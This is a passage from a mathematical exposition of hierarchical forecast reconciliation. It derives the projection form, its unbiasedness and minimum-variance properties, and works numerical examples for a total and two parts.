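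Covariances change the shares too. Suppose the errors of A and B had a covariance of 2, because the same surprises affect both products. Then WC′ = (8, −6, −6), CWC′ = 20 and λ = 0.5, so the reconciled forecast is (106, 63, 43). Adjustments to A and B now close 60% of the gap instead of 50%, because positively correlated errors make the sum of the two forecasts less reliable.

Reconciliation can change the forecast of a series that appears in no constraint. If a fourth series D has a forecast error with variance 4 and covariance 4 with the error of T, its entry in WC′ is 4, so its forecast falls by 4 × 0.625 = 2.5. The incoherence is evidence that T's forecast is too high, and when T's forecast is too high, D's usually is too.

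Covariances can also cancel out of the reconciled forecast. *Automobile demand forecasting* (2025) gives base forecasts of 1.5 and 5.6 for two parts and 8.7 for their total, which exceeds their sum by 1.6. OLS moves each series by a third of this gap, giving 2.033, 6.133 and 8.167. A second version uses error variances of 4, 9 and 16.6 together with covariances, which the paper first multiplies by 0.7, and gives 1.716, 6.086 and 7.803. The total now moves by 56% of the gap, the same share as the variances alone would give.

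The covariances don't contribute to the difference in this case. The variance of the sum of the two parts' errors is 4 + 9 + 2 × 1.8 = 16.6, the same as the total's variance, and the other covariances fit the same pattern. The original matrix therefore describes errors that always add up, and such errors can't produce any incoherence. Multiplying the covariances by 0.7 breaks the pattern, but the resulting shares are 4, 9 and 16.6 divided by their sum, the same as the shares from the variances alone. Without this scaling, CWC′ would be zero and the formula would not work.

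### Reconciliation as a projection

The formula multiplies the base forecast by a single matrix:

ỹ = Mŷ, where M = I − WC′(CWC′)⁻¹C

In the example this is

```
         T      A      B
   T    0.50   0.50   0.50
   A    0.25   0.75  -0.25
   B    0.25  -0.25   0.75
```

Each row gives the weights for one reconciled forecast. For A, the reconciled forecast is 0.25 × 110 + 0.75 × 60 − 0.25 × 40 = 62.5. Bisaglia and colleagues describe reconciliation as a kind of forecast combination in which the forecasts come from different series instead of several models of one series.

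M has three properties. Their proofs use two facts, that C times WC′(CWC′)⁻¹ is the identity matrix and that CS = 0.

- CM = C − C = 0, so Mŷ is coherent for every ŷ.
- MS = S, because the part that M subtracts contains CS, which is zero. A forecast that is already coherent stays as it is.
- M² = M, because M² = M − WC′(CWC′)⁻¹CM and CM is zero. Reconciling twice gives the same result as reconciling once.

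A matrix with M² = M is a projection. Bottom-up forecasting is also a projection, the limiting case in which the variance of T's error grows without bound and reconciliation changes only T's forecast. Top-down forecasting with fixed shares is not a projection onto the coherent subspace, because it can change a forecast that is already coherent. For example, shares of 60% and 40% turn (100, 50, 50) into (100, 60, 40).

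Panagiotelis and three co-authors showed in 2021 that many existing reconciliation methods are projections of this kind. The coherent forecasts form a plane, the base forecast is a point off it, and the methods differ in the direction they move the point to reach the plane. The matrix W determines that direction. OLS moves the point in the direction C′ = (1, −1, −1), which is perpendicular to the plane, so the projection is orthogonal. With variances of 8, 4 and 4, the direction is (2, −1, −1), which is not perpendicular to the plane, so the projection is oblique.

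Another way to see the oblique case is to draw the surface of all points at a given weighted distance from the base forecast. With equal weights, the surface is a sphere. With the variances of the example, it is an ellipsoid, longer in the direction of T because a given change in T adds less to the weighted distance. As the distance increases, the ellipsoid grows until it first touches the plane at (105, 62.5, 42.5).

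The projection becomes orthogonal if each series is divided by its own standard deviation, so that T becomes T/√8, A becomes A/2 and B becomes B/2, because the weighted distance is then the ordinary Euclidean distance. When W has covariances, multiplying the vector of series by the inverse of W's square root has the same effect.

### The regression form gives the same forecasts

Hyndman and colleagues reached reconciliation through a regression, with the free series as unknowns. Their approach replaces the constraint with the substitution y = Sb and minimises ½(Sb − ŷ)′W⁻¹(Sb − ŷ) over b, with no constraint left to impose. Setting the slopes to zero gives S′W⁻¹(Sb − ŷ) = 0, and so

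ỹ = S(S′W⁻¹S)⁻¹S′W⁻¹ŷ

The inverse exists because the columns of S are linearly independent and W⁻¹ is positive definite. In the example, multiplying the two equations for the free series by 8 gives 3A + B = 230 and A + 3B = 190. The solution is A = 62.5 and B = 42.5, so the total is 105.

Both routes minimise the same distance over the same set, and the minimum is unique, so they give the same forecast. A short direct proof also shows that the matrices are equal. Call the regression matrix P. The matrix S has n − p columns and WC′ has p, and these n columns are linearly independent. Suppose Sa + WC′b = 0 for some vectors a and b. Multiplying by C removes the first term and leaves CWC′b = 0, so b is zero. Then Sa = 0, so a is zero too. Every vector of length n is therefore a combination of these columns, so two matrices are equal if they give the same result when multiplied by each column.

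- On S, both leave the columns unchanged. MS = S from above, and PS = S because (S′W⁻¹S)⁻¹S′W⁻¹S is the identity.
- On WC′, both give zero. MWC′ = WC′ − WC′ = 0, and PWC′ contains S′C′, which is the transpose of CS and so is zero.

Hence M = P. The two forms differ in the computation they require, since the constraint form inverts a p × p matrix, while the regression form inverts both W and an (n − p) × (n − p) matrix.

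The original regression required the covariance matrix of the base forecasts' deviations from the unknown means of the series, and MinT replaced it with the covariance matrix of their deviations from the outcomes. Wickramasuriya (2021) proved in *Properties of point forecast reconciliation approaches* that both matrices give the same reconciled forecasts.

Let Σ be the first matrix. The outcomes' variation around their means can't be predicted from past data, so it is uncorrelated with forecasts made from that data. W therefore equals Σ plus the covariance matrix of this variation. The outcomes and their means are both coherent, so that covariance matrix has the form SΩS′, where Ω is the covariance matrix of the free series around their means. Since S′C′ = 0, it follows that WC′ = ΣC′. The formula uses W only through WC′ and its transpose, so replacing W with Σ does not change the reconciled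 forecast.

For instance, if the unpredictable parts of A and B are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, then SΩS′ and Σ are

```
   SΩS′ =   2   1   1        Σ =   6  -1  -1
            1   1   0             -1   3   0
            1   0   1             -1   0   3
```

and ΣC′ = (6 + 1 + 1, −1 − 3, −1 − 3) = (8, −4, −4), the same as WC′. The replacement that made MinT practical therefore loses nothing. As Wickramasuriya points out, it also means that OLS can be the right choice when the base forecast errors have unequal variances. It is enough for Σ to be a multiple of the identity matrix.

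### What it guarantees for a single outcome

The expansion that proved uniqueness holds for every coherent y, and the actual outcome is coherent. With the outcome in place of y, it becomes

(y − ŷ)′W⁻¹(y − ŷ) = (y − ỹ)′W⁻¹(y − ỹ) + (ỹ − ŷ)′W⁻¹(ỹ − ŷ)

This is Pythagoras' theorem for the weighted distance, with the right angle at the reconciled forecast. The last term can't be negative, so reconciliation never increases the weighted distance to the outcome. The reduction is known in advance, and in the example it is 6.25 for every outcome that satisfies T = A + B.

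The proof doesn't use probability, so it holds even if the base forecasts are biased or W is a bad estimate of the error covariances. But the guarantee's usefulness depends on the distance it concerns. The 2019 paper that introduced MinT used this inequality to argue that MinT forecasts were at least as good as the base forecasts. Panagiotelis and co-authors, and then Wickramasuriya, pointed out that this holds only when error is measured using the same W.

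Suppose sales turn out to be (114, 67, 47). The base errors are 4, 7 and 7, and the reconciled errors are 9, 4.5 and 4.5. The weighted distance falls from 26.5 to 20.25, as guaranteed, but the plain sum of squared errors rises from 114 to 121.5. All three base forecasts were too low, and reconciliation lowered the total further. OLS reduces the plain sum to 80.67 and can never increase it, because it weights all errors equally. If sales are instead (96, 58, 38), which is equally far from the reconciled forecast on the other side, the original reconciliation reduces the plain sum from 204 to 121.5.

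| Outcome | Error measure | Base forecast | Variances 8, 4, 4 | OLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (114, 67, 47) | Plain sum of squares | 114 | 121.5 | 80.67 |
| (114, 67, 47) | Weighted distance | 26.5 | 20.25 | 13.44 |
| (96, 58, 38) | Plain sum of squares | 204 | 121.5 | 170.67 |
| (96, 58, 38) | Weighted distance | 26.5 | 20.25 | 28.44 |

For the second outcome, OLS increases the weighted error. For the first, OLS has a smaller error than the variance-based forecast, even on the weighted distance. This is possible because the theorem compares a reconciled forecast only with the base forecast, not with other reconciled forecasts. Averaged over the two outcomes, the variance-based forecast has the smaller error on both measures, which is consistent with the claim that it has the smallest variance on average.

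Nespoli and colleagues write the base error as the adjustment plus the reconciled error, which shows when reconciliation increases the unweighted sum of squared errors. Squaring the base error gives the squares of both terms plus twice their inner product. For the first outcome, the adjustment is (−5, 2.5, 2.5) and the reconciled error is (9, 4.5, 4.5). The squared adjustment is 37.5 and twice the inner product is −45, so the base sum of 114 is 7.5 lower than the reconciled sum of 121.5. Only an orthogonal projection, not an oblique one, makes the inner product zero for every outcome.

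Wickramasuriya bounds the possible damage using the largest singular value of the projection matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch a vector. This value is 1 for an orthogonal projection and more than 1 for any other. In the example it is about 1.061, so reconciliation can increase the plain sum of squared errors by at most 12.5%. The sum increases by that much, from 300 to 337.5, when sales are (120, 70, 50) and each base forecast is 10 too low.

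### Weights as costs

The guarantee holds only for the distance in the formula, so a forecaster can choose that distance according to which errors matter. Van Erven and Cugliari do this by weighting each series by the importance of its errors. In their game, the forecaster picks a coherent forecast, then an opponent picks the outcome. The forecaster tries to minimize the loss of the new forecast minus the loss of the base forecast. The best choice is the projection whose W has the reciprocals of the weights on its diagonal, and its loss is no greater than that of the base forecast, whatever the outcome. This result doesn't require the base forecasts to be unbiased.

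If the firm's cost weights were 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4, this method would also produce (105, 62.5, 42.5). Van Erven and Cugliari call the agreement a formal coincidence and warn that weights chosen for costs need not be good ones for sharing information between the levels. Cost weights reflect how expensive errors are, which need not match how likely they are.

Their method also allows limits on the outcome. Suppose the product managers are certain that A and B will each be within 2 units of their base forecasts. The adjustment to each, which would be 2.5 without the limits, is then capped at 2, and the reconciled forecast is (104, 62, 42). The reduction in weighted distance is no longer fixed, but if the outcome falls within the limits, it is still at least the distance moved, here 6.5.

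Simulations in the same chapter show how much a mismatch between the projection and the loss can worsen the forecasts. Two regions had random movements that cancelled exactly in the total, and an error in the total counted ten times as much as an equal error in a region. Over 100 runs, the projection with matching weights cut the loss of the base forecasts by a median of 45%, while OLS increased it by a median of 80%. Matching weights never increased the loss in any of the 15 settings, but OLS did better in one of them, where the two regions had very different weights.

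On real data the gains were much smaller. For French electricity demand, split into 17 tariffs, the method cut the loss by 1.6% to 2.5%, depending on the weight of the total, compared with 0.2% to 0.4% for OLS. The limits that worked best contained only about a tenth of recent errors in each tariff, so most outcomes fell outside them and the theorem did not apply. Van Erven and Cugliari chose the width of these limits using the same data on which they report results, which probably overstates the gains.

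## Why the projection keeps unbiased forecasts unbiased

Reconciliation never increases the weighted distance to the outcome. It also doesn't introduce bias, so if the base forecasts are unbiased, the reconciled forecasts are too.

Write E(y) for the mean of the outcome vector y, and call that mean μ. An unbiased base forecast then has E(ŷ) = μ.

### The proof

1. Every outcome satisfies Cy = 0, so Cμ = E(Cy) = 0. The mean is coherent.
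2. M leaves coherent vectors unchanged, so Mμ = μ.
3. The entries of M are fixed numbers, so E(Mŷ) = M E(ŷ) = Mμ = μ.

Suppose the mean is μ = (100, 60, 40), and the base forecast is equally likely to be (110, 60, 40) or (90, 60, 40). This forecast is unbiased because it averages μ. With variances of 8, 4 and 4, reconciliation turns the first vector into (105, 62.5, 42.5) and the second into (95, 57.5, 37.5), which also average μ. Each series moves by a fixed share of the incoherence, which is +10 half the time and −10 the other half, so the movements cancel on average.

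The proof requires the constraint to hold in the data, but it doesn't require normally distributed errors, independent errors or accurate forecasts. In the ledger with uncoded sales, Cμ is 4 instead of 0, so the first step fails.

The three steps depend on W only through the requirement that M leave coherent vectors unchanged, which it does for every positive definite W. A bad W therefore makes the forecasts noisier without biasing them. Suppose a forecaster wrongly sets the variances to 1, 10,000 and 1, which treats the forecast of A as very unreliable. The projection then removes the incoherence almost entirely by changing A's forecast, and the two base forecasts become almost exactly (110, 70, 40) and (90, 50, 40). These still average (100, 60, 40). But A's forecast is now nearly equal to T's forecast minus B's, so if the true variances are 8, 4 and 4, its error variance rises from 4 to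 about 12. The three variances add up to about 24, compared with 16 for the base forecasts and 10 with the right W.

### Testing other methods

Hyndman and colleagues wrote every existing method for hierarchies as a product SP, where P turns the base forecasts into forecasts of the free series and S is the summing matrix. Their condition for unbiasedness was SPS = S. With M = SP, this is MS = S, so the method leaves every coherent vector unchanged.

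For three series, a linear method leaves every coherent vector unchanged if it does so for two that are not multiples of each other. This is because every coherent vector is a combination of those two.

| Method | Result for (100, 60, 40) | Result for (100, 50, 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Projection with any W | unchanged | unchanged |
| Bottom-up | unchanged | unchanged |
| Total kept at its base forecast, parts adjusted | unchanged | unchanged |
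| Top-down, equal shares | (100, 50, 50) | unchanged |
| Top-down, shares of 60% and 40% | (100, 60, 40) | (100, 60, 40) |

Bottom-up forecasting keeps unbiased forecasts unbiased because adding the parts of a coherent vector gives back its total. Top-down forecasting with equal shares can introduce bias. If the mean is (100, 60, 40) for the total, A and B, and the forecast of the total is unbiased, the method forecasts 50 for A on average, which is 10 too low, and 50 for B, which is 10 too high. Shares of 60% and 40% remove this bias but introduce one when A and B have equal means. *Exactness Matters for Physical Rule Enforcement* (2026) proves that, in general, top-down forecasting leaves a coherent vector unchanged exactly when its parts already have the fixed proportions.

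The same paper also considers moving only part of the way towards the top-down forecast, but the result is neither coherent nor unbiased. A half step turns (100, 60, 40) into (100, 55, 45), which has half the bias of the full step. It turns the base forecast (110, 60, 40) into (110, 57.5, 47.5), which misses the constraint by 5.

Top-down forecasting is biased because it ignores the forecasts of the parts, not because it leaves the total unchanged. The third method in the table also keeps the total, and it forecasts A correctly, as (100 + 60 − 40)/2 = 60. Zhang and colleagues prove that their method for immutable forecasts passes the test in general.

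Holding the total at its unbiased forecast keeps the reconciled forecasts unbiased, but setting it to a chosen number can bias them. If the finance department fixes the total at 110 regardless of the forecast, and the mean is (100, 60, 40), the reconciled forecasts average (110, 65, 45). They are biased because the outcomes don't satisfy the constraint T = 110.

The projection keeps unbiased forecasts unbiased partly because it is linear. Top-down forecasting with shares taken from the forecasts of the parts also leaves every coherent vector unchanged, because a coherent vector already has the right shares. But it can create a bias, since the shares are ratios and the mean of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the means. Suppose the forecasts of T and B are always 100 and 40, and the forecast of A is equally likely to be 70 or 50. All three are unbiased if the mean of (T, A, B) is (100,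 60, 40). The method gives A either 100 × 70/110 = 63.64 or 100 × 50/90 = 55.56, which average 59.60 instead of 60. The bias is small here, but it grows with the noise in the forecasts of the parts.

### Why an unbiased method must be a projection

Leaving coherent vectors unchanged is sufficient to keep unbiased forecasts unbiased. *Conformal Prediction for Hierarchical Data* (Principato, Stoltz and colleagues, 2024), a paper on prediction intervals, gives a converse that it credits to Hyndman and colleagues. If a matrix M always produces coherent forecasts and keeps unbiased forecasts unbiased for every coherent mean, then M is a projection onto the coherent subspace.

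The proof has four steps.

1. M always produces coherent vectors, so M = SG for some matrix G.
2. Every coherent mean has the form Sβ, where β lists the means of the free series. Unbiasedness requires MSβ = Sβ. If this holds for every β, then MS = S.
3. Replacing M by SG gives SGS = S. Multiplying by (S′S)⁻¹S′ gives GS = I.
4. Therefore M² = SGSG = SG = M, and M leaves every coherent vector unchanged.

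The condition M² = M is not enough by itself to keep unbiased forecasts unbiased. Applying top-down with equal shares twice gives the same result as applying it once, so its matrix is also a projection, but only onto the line of multiples of (2, 1, 1), which is just part of the plane. Papers often leave out this qualification. For example, Wickramasuriya's *Probabilistic forecast reconciliation under the Gaussian framework* (2021) reports that SG is a projection if and only if SGS = S, an equivalence that holds only for projections onto the whole coherent subspace.

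Conversely, every projection M onto the coherent subspace comes from the reconciliation formula with some W, so the forecaster can obtain any such projection by choosing W. The matrix I − M maps every coherent vector to zero, so it has the form KC for some matrix K with p columns. Since CM = 0, it follows that CKC = C and hence CK = I. Let W = KK′ + SS′, which is positive definite because the columns of K and S together are linearly independent. Then WC′ = K and CWC′ = I, so the formula gives I − KC, which is M.

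For bottom-up forecasting, K is (1, 0, 0), because the total absorbs the whole incoherence, and W is

```
        T  A  B
   T    3  1  1
   A    1  1  0
   B    1  0  1
```

These are the covariances if the error of T is the sum of the errors of A and B plus unrelated noise with variance 1. The direct forecast of the total then adds noise but no information, so bottom-up is the right method. Anyone who uses a linear method that is coherent, and unbiased for every coherent mean, is choosing a W, at least implicitly.

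### When the means fill only part of the plane

The converse, that unbiased reconciled forecasts imply SGS = S, depends on requiring unbiasedness for every coherent mean. Hyndman and colleagues omitted this condition when they concluded that top-down methods "can never give unbiased forecasts", and many later papers repeat the claim. Wickramasuriya also omits it in stating that reconciled forecasts are unbiased "if and only if" SGS = S.

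Nguyen and colleagues corrected this in May 2026. The condition is sufficient, but it's necessary only if the means can lie anywhere in the coherent subspace. If the means always lie in a smaller part of that subspace, M only has to leave that part unchanged.

Their counterexample has the same three series. An unobserved factor f, such as the general state of demand, drives both parts:

- f = 0.6 × last period's f + noise
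- A = 1 + 0.8f + noise
- B = 1 + 0.8f + noise
- T = A + B

The three noise terms are independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the forecaster sees the past of T, A and B but never f. Let m be the mean of the next f given that past. The means of A and B are both 1 + 0.8m and the mean of T is 2 + 1.6m, so every possible mean vector is a multiple of (2, 1, 1). Splitting the mean of T equally therefore gives the correct means for A and B. If the base forecasts are unbiased, so are the top-down forecasts, even though the method changes forecasts that already add up, such as (100, 60, 40).

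If the means of the free series are always combinations of the columns of a matrix F, the weaker condition is MSF = SF instead of MS = S. In the example, F is the single column (1, 1), so SF = (2, 1, 1), which top-down reconciliation with equal shares leaves unchanged.

The exception disappears if the constant for A rises from 1 to 2 and nothing else changes. A's share of the total mean is then 2/3 when m is 0 and 2.8/4.6, or about 61%, when m is 1. No fixed share is right in both cases, so every version of top-down forecasting is biased for some m. With two parts, fixed shares work only if the constants and the effects of the factor are in the same proportion.

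Nguyen and colleagues point out that factor models with a few common drivers are plausible for detailed series, so means confined to a smaller subspace may not be rare. But a forecaster who relies on this has to know the subspace and pick a method that leaves it unchanged. A projection onto the whole coherent subspace keeps unbiased forecasts unbiased without that knowledge.

### Unbiased on average and unbiased given the information

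Part of the confusion comes from two meanings of "unbiased". A forecast is unconditionally unbiased if its errors have mean zero over all occasions, and conditionally unbiased if they have mean zero given all the information available when the forecaster makes it. Conditional unbiasedness is stronger, since errors that average zero in every situation also average zero overall.

Suppose the means of the total, A and B are (100, 60, 40) in odd months and (100, 40, 60) in even months. A top-down method starts with a forecast of the total that is unbiased in every month and splits it equally between A and B. Its forecast for A is then on average 10 too low in odd months and 10 too high in even months. These errors cancel over the year, so the forecast is unconditionally unbiased. But it is conditionally biased, because the month determines whether the forecast is expected to be too low or too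 high.

The three-step proof works for both meanings of unbiasedness. The conditional version replaces every mean with the mean given the available information. Because the constraint holds for every outcome, the conditional mean is also coherent, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

If the series have constant long-run means, unconditional unbiasedness is a less demanding test than conditional unbiasedness, because the method needs to leave only one vector, μ, unchanged. Top-down forecasting with the correct long-run shares does so. Conditional means change as information arrives, which usually rules out fixed shares. The original argument by Hyndman and colleagues mixes the two meanings, because it defines unbiasedness without conditioning and then uses the mean of the bottom-level series given the past. Ando and Narita's *An Alternative Proof of Minimum Trace Reconciliation* (2022)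 states the conditional assumption explicitly.

### How a conditionally unbiased forecast can be incoherent

The conditional version has an awkward consequence. Call the shared information I, and suppose the forecaster computes ŷ from I and nothing else. Anyone who has I can work out ŷ exactly, so the mean of ŷ given I is ŷ itself. Conditional unbiasedness says that this mean equals the mean of y given I. Therefore

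ŷ = E(y | I), and Cŷ = E(Cy | I) = 0

where the bar means "given". The forecast is the conditional mean, so it is already coherent and there is nothing to reconcile. A base forecast such as (110, 60, 40) can't be conditionally unbiased in this sense, however good the model behind it.

Nguyen and colleagues resolve the conflict by adding a noise term:

ŷ = E(y | I) + ε, with E(ε | I) = 0

The information in I must not help predict the noise ε. For example, if the conditional mean were (105, 62.5, 42.5), the base forecast (110, 60, 40) would contain noise of (5, −2.5, −2.5), which the past data could not help predict. Wickramasuriya makes a similar assumption for the regression form of reconciliation, that the deviations of the base forecasts from the means are independent of past observations.

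It's hard to say where such noise would come from in practice. A manager's arbitrary adjustment might qualify, or a fitting procedure that starts from random numbers. Ordinary estimation error does not, because it is a function of the data. If a forecaster estimates a trend from the past 24 months and gets it slightly wrong, the error is a fixed number given those months, and there is no reason to expect it to be zero. Nguyen and colleagues call the assumption "a very strong requirement" because it implies that the base forecasts already contain everything useful in the history of all the series.

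Incoherence usually arises because each forecast uses only its own series' past. For the one-factor process, Nguyen and colleagues derive the best forecast of each series from its own history. Suppose that after a long spell at the average, in which T, A and B are 2, 1 and 1, both A and B rise to 2 and T rises to 4. The forecaster of A can't tell how much of the rise is noise and predicts 0.4 + 0.6 × 2 − 0.33 × 1 = 1.27. The forecaster of B predicts the same. Noise partly cancels in the total, so the forecaster of T trusts the rise more and predicts 0.8 + 0.6 × 4 − 0.24 × 2 = 2.72. The forecasts for A and B add up to 2.54, so the base forecasts violate the constraint by 0.18.

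In this process the difference A − B is pure noise, so the history of the total contains all the information in the data about f. The mean given all the data is (2.72, 1.36, 1.36). The forecasts of A and B are each 0.09 too low, as someone who also looked at the total would know. After an equally large fall they would be 0.09 too high. The base forecasts are therefore unconditionally unbiased but conditionally biased.

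Nguyen and colleagues note that forecasts of this kind are conditionally unbiased only if no series helps predict any other, which is very unlikely in real data. For most published applications, the preservation proof therefore guarantees only that the reconciled errors average zero over many occasions, not that they have mean zero given everything known at the time.

### When W is an estimate

The third step of the proof used the fact that M is fixed. In practice the forecaster estimates W from past errors, so the matrix itself is uncertain. Write M̂ for the projection computed from the estimate. It still leaves every coherent vector unchanged. The outcome y is coherent, so M̂y = y and

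y − M̂ŷ = M̂y − M̂ŷ = M̂(y − ŷ)

The reconciled error is the product of the estimated projection and the base error, and the mean of a product need not equal the product of the means. If the size of the weights is related to the sign of the error, the reconciled forecasts can be biased.

Suppose the forecasts of A and B are always right and the forecast of T is equally likely to be 4 too high or 4 too low, so all three are unconditionally unbiased. In the months when T's forecast is too high, the estimated variances of T, A and B happen to be 6, 1 and 1, so 6/8 of the adjustment is made to T. Its forecast falls by 3 and ends up 1 too high. In the months when it is too low, the estimates are 2, 3 and 3, so only 2/8 of the adjustment is made to T. Its forecast rises by 1 and ends up 3 too low. On average, the reconciled forecast of T is 1 too low, and those of A and B are each 0.5 too low.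 If the forecaster had used either variance matrix every month, the reconciled forecasts would have stayed unbiased.

Several conditions rule this out, as long as the means involved exist:

- **M̂ is independent of the new base errors.** The mean of the product is then E(M̂)E(y − ŷ), which is zero if the base forecasts are unconditionally unbiased. Principato and colleagues arrange this by estimating the matrix on separate data. Their argument assumes independent observations, which time series seldom provide.
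- **The base forecasts are conditionally unbiased, and M̂ depends only on the same information.** Given I, the matrix M̂ is a fixed number in every entry, so E(M̂(y − ŷ) | I) = M̂E(y − ŷ | I) = 0. Independence isn't necessary. The usual estimate of W, an average of products of past errors, is a function of past data and qualifies.
- **The errors are symmetric.** Suppose that reversing the signs of all the errors, past and new, gives an equally probable set of errors. Products of errors don't change when both signs flip, so the estimated W and M̂ stay the same while the reconciled error changes sign. Each reconciled error is then as likely as its opposite, and the mean is zero.

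Symmetry is the most useful of these in ordinary practice, where forecasters fit each series separately and estimate W from past errors. It holds for the one-factor process, for example, because all the errors there are weighted sums of normal noise with mean zero. Symmetry is doubtful for series such as daily sales of a slow-moving product, where sales are zero on most days and the occasional surprise is large and positive. The weights may well then depend on the sign of recent errors, and if those errors persist into the next period, the estimated matrix can introduce a bias that a fixed one would not.

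## Why it has the smallest variance among unbiased linear combinations

Bottom-up forecasting, OLS and every other projection onto the coherent subspace keep unbiased forecasts unbiased, so a forecaster has to choose among them by another criterion, such as variance. If W is the covariance matrix of the base forecast errors, the projection that uses W gives every series an error variance no larger than any other projection does.

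In the minimum-variance problem, the forecaster chooses one matrix in advance, applies it to every base forecast, and scores it by an average over all the errors that might occur. In the closest-vector problem, the forecaster had a single base forecast and had to find three numbers, and W could be any positive definite matrix. The two problems have the same solution, but the minimum-variance claim holds only if W describes the real errors.

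### Choosing a matrix

Any linear method that gives coherent forecasts has the form ỹ = SGŷ, where G produces the forecasts of the free series, and it keeps unbiased forecasts unbiased if GS = I. The reconciled error is then SG(y − ŷ), and its covariance matrix is SGWG′S′. The problem that Wickramasuriya and colleagues posed is

minimise tr(SGWG′S′) subject to GS = I

The expression includes only the errors that come from the base forecasts, so without the constraint its minimum would be at G = 0, which forecasts zero for every series.

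In the running example G has two rows and three columns, and GS = I fixes four of the six entries in terms of the other two. Call those two g and h. The forecasts are then

- A: gT̂ + (1 − g)Â − gB̂
- B: hT̂ − hÂ + (1 − h)B̂
- T: (g + h)T̂ + (1 − g − h)(Â + B̂)

where T̂, Â and B̂ are the base forecasts. With uncorrelated errors and variances of 8, 4 and 4, the error variance of A is 8g² + 4(1 − g)² + 4g², which is smallest at g = 1/4, where it equals 3. The same calculation for B gives h = 1/4 and a variance of 3. The variance of T is 8(g + h)² + 8(1 − g − h)², which is smallest when g + h = 1/2, where it equals 4. The values that are best for A and B add up to exactly the value that is best for T, so the forecaster doesn't have to trade one series off against another.

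| Method | g and h | Variance of T | Variance of A | Variance of B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | – | 8 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Bottom-up | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Total kept, parts adjusted | 1/2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| OLS | 1/3 | 4.44 | 3.11 | 3.11 | 10.67 |
| MinT | 1/4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |

### The matrix of multipliers

In general GS = I is a whole table of constraints, one for each pair of free series, and each needs its own multiplier. Ando and Narita, in *An Alternative Proof of Minimum Trace Reconciliation*, put the multipliers in a square matrix Λ and work with

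L(G) = tr(SGWG′S′) + tr(Λ′(I − GS))

The last trace multiplies each entry of I − GS by the matching entry of Λ and adds the results. Now replace G by G + H, where H is any small matrix of the same shape. To first order, L changes by

tr(H(2WG′S′S − SΛ′))

At a minimum this must be zero for every H, which is only possible if the matrix in the inner brackets is zero. Therefore

G′S′S = ½W⁻¹SΛ′

Multiplying by S′ on the left removes G, because S′G′ = (GS)′ = I. This leaves S′S = ½S′W⁻¹SΛ′, so ½Λ′ = (S′W⁻¹S)⁻¹S′S. Putting this back gives

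G′S′S = W⁻¹S(S′W⁻¹S)⁻¹S′S

The matrix S′S is invertible because the columns of S are independent, so it cancels from both sides. Transposing what remains gives

G = (S′W⁻¹S)⁻¹S′W⁻¹

The objective is a convex quadratic function of G and the constraints are linear, so this point is a minimum. The product SG is the regression form of the projection matrix M, which equals I − WC′(CWC′)⁻¹C, as shown in the section on Lagrange multipliers.

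In the example,

```
   (S′W⁻¹S)⁻¹ =   3  -1        G =  0.25   0.75  -0.25
                 -1   3             0.25  -0.25   0.75
```

The left-hand matrix is the error covariance matrix of the reconciled parts, with variances of 3 and a covariance of −1. Half of Λ has 5s on its diagonal and 1s elsewhere, and its trace, 10, is the smallest attainable sum of variances. In general, the trace of half of Λ equals the minimum of the objective, tr((S′W⁻¹S)⁻¹S′S).

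### Weights on the series cancel out

Some series matter more than others. In Ando and Narita's example, a forecast of GDP and its expenditure components, GDP usually gets most of the attention. A forecaster might hope to improve the GDP forecast at the expense of the others by minimising a weighted sum of the variances, tr(QSGWG′S′), with a large entry for GDP in the weight matrix Q.

Weighting the errors by a matrix Q does not change the solution. S′QS replaces S′S in the derivation and cancels at the end in the same way, as Panagiotelis and three co-authors proved in 2021. In the example, a weight of 100 on the total still gives g = h = 1/4, since those values already minimise the variance of T. The cost weights of van Erven and Cugliari did change the forecasts, but their method is designed to guarantee a result for every outcome, whereas this one minimises an average.

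Ando and Narita state the result for any symmetric invertible Q, which is too broad. Suppose Q is diagonal, with −10 for T and 1 for each part. This Q is invertible, but making the forecast of T worse lowers the objective without limit, so no best G exists. Requiring Q to be positive definite rules this out.

The fact that the weights don't matter also fixes a flaw in the original proof. Wickramasuriya and colleagues found the G that minimises tr(GWG′), which is a lower bound on the sum of all the variances, tr(SGWG′S′), rather than the sum itself. But a function and its lower bound can have their minima at different points. Ando and Narita give the example of 2x² − 4x + 4, which is never below x² but is smallest at x = 1, while x² is smallest at x = 0. They called the original proof indirect in the 2022 version of their paper, and called this step a gap in the 2024 journal version.

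Ando and Narita fill this gap in two ways. The derivation above works on the original objective, so it needs no bound. They also explain why the bound led to the right formula. The quantity tr(GWG′) is the sum of the error variances of only the free series, here A and B. This is also a weighted sum of variances, and can be written with a Q for which S′QS = I, so it has the same minimiser as the original objective. The smallest sum for A and B is 3 + 3 = 6, and the G that achieves it also gives T its smallest variance. Ando and Narita therefore think the trace is not essential to the method and that "optimal unbiased reconciliation" would be a better name for it.

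### Every series gains

The weighted result suggests that the optimal projection is best for each series separately. A direct proof shows this without derivatives and also gives the size of the gain.

Let M be the optimal projection, let N be any other matrix that produces coherent forecasts and satisfies NS = S, and let D = N − M.

1. Both matrices leave coherent vectors unchanged, so DS = 0. Each row of D is then a combination of the rows of C, and D = KC for some matrix K.
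2. MWC′ = WC′ − WC′ = 0, so MWD′ = MWC′K′ = 0.
3. The error covariance matrix under N is (M + D)W(M + D)′. By step 2 the cross terms vanish, which leaves MWM′ + DWD′.

The matrix DWD′ is positive semi-definite because x′DWD′x equals (D′x)′W(D′x) for any vector of weights x, and this is at least zero since W is positive definite. Setting x to 1 for one series and 0 for the others shows that no series has a smaller error variance under N than under M. If the variances have the same sum under N and M, D must be zero, so the optimal matrix is unique.

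For OLS, K is (1/6, 1/12, 1/12). The incoherence has variance 16, so the extra variances are 16/36 = 0.44 for T and 16/144 = 0.11 for each part, as in the table.

Any other unbiased linear method adds further multiples of the incoherence to the forecast reconciled under M. The errors of that forecast are uncorrelated with the incoherence, so these additions can only increase the variance. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the version with W estimated from past errors also changes forecasts only in response to incoherence. If the base forecast had been (100, 60, 40) and sales came to (120, 70, 50), the incoherence would have been zero and reconciliation would have left the forecast unchanged despite its large errors.

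Since MWM′ = MW, the reduced covariance matrix has a short formula:

MW = W − WC′(CWC′)⁻¹CW

In the example this is

```
        T  A  B
   T    4  2  2
   A    2  3 -1
   B    2 -1  3
```

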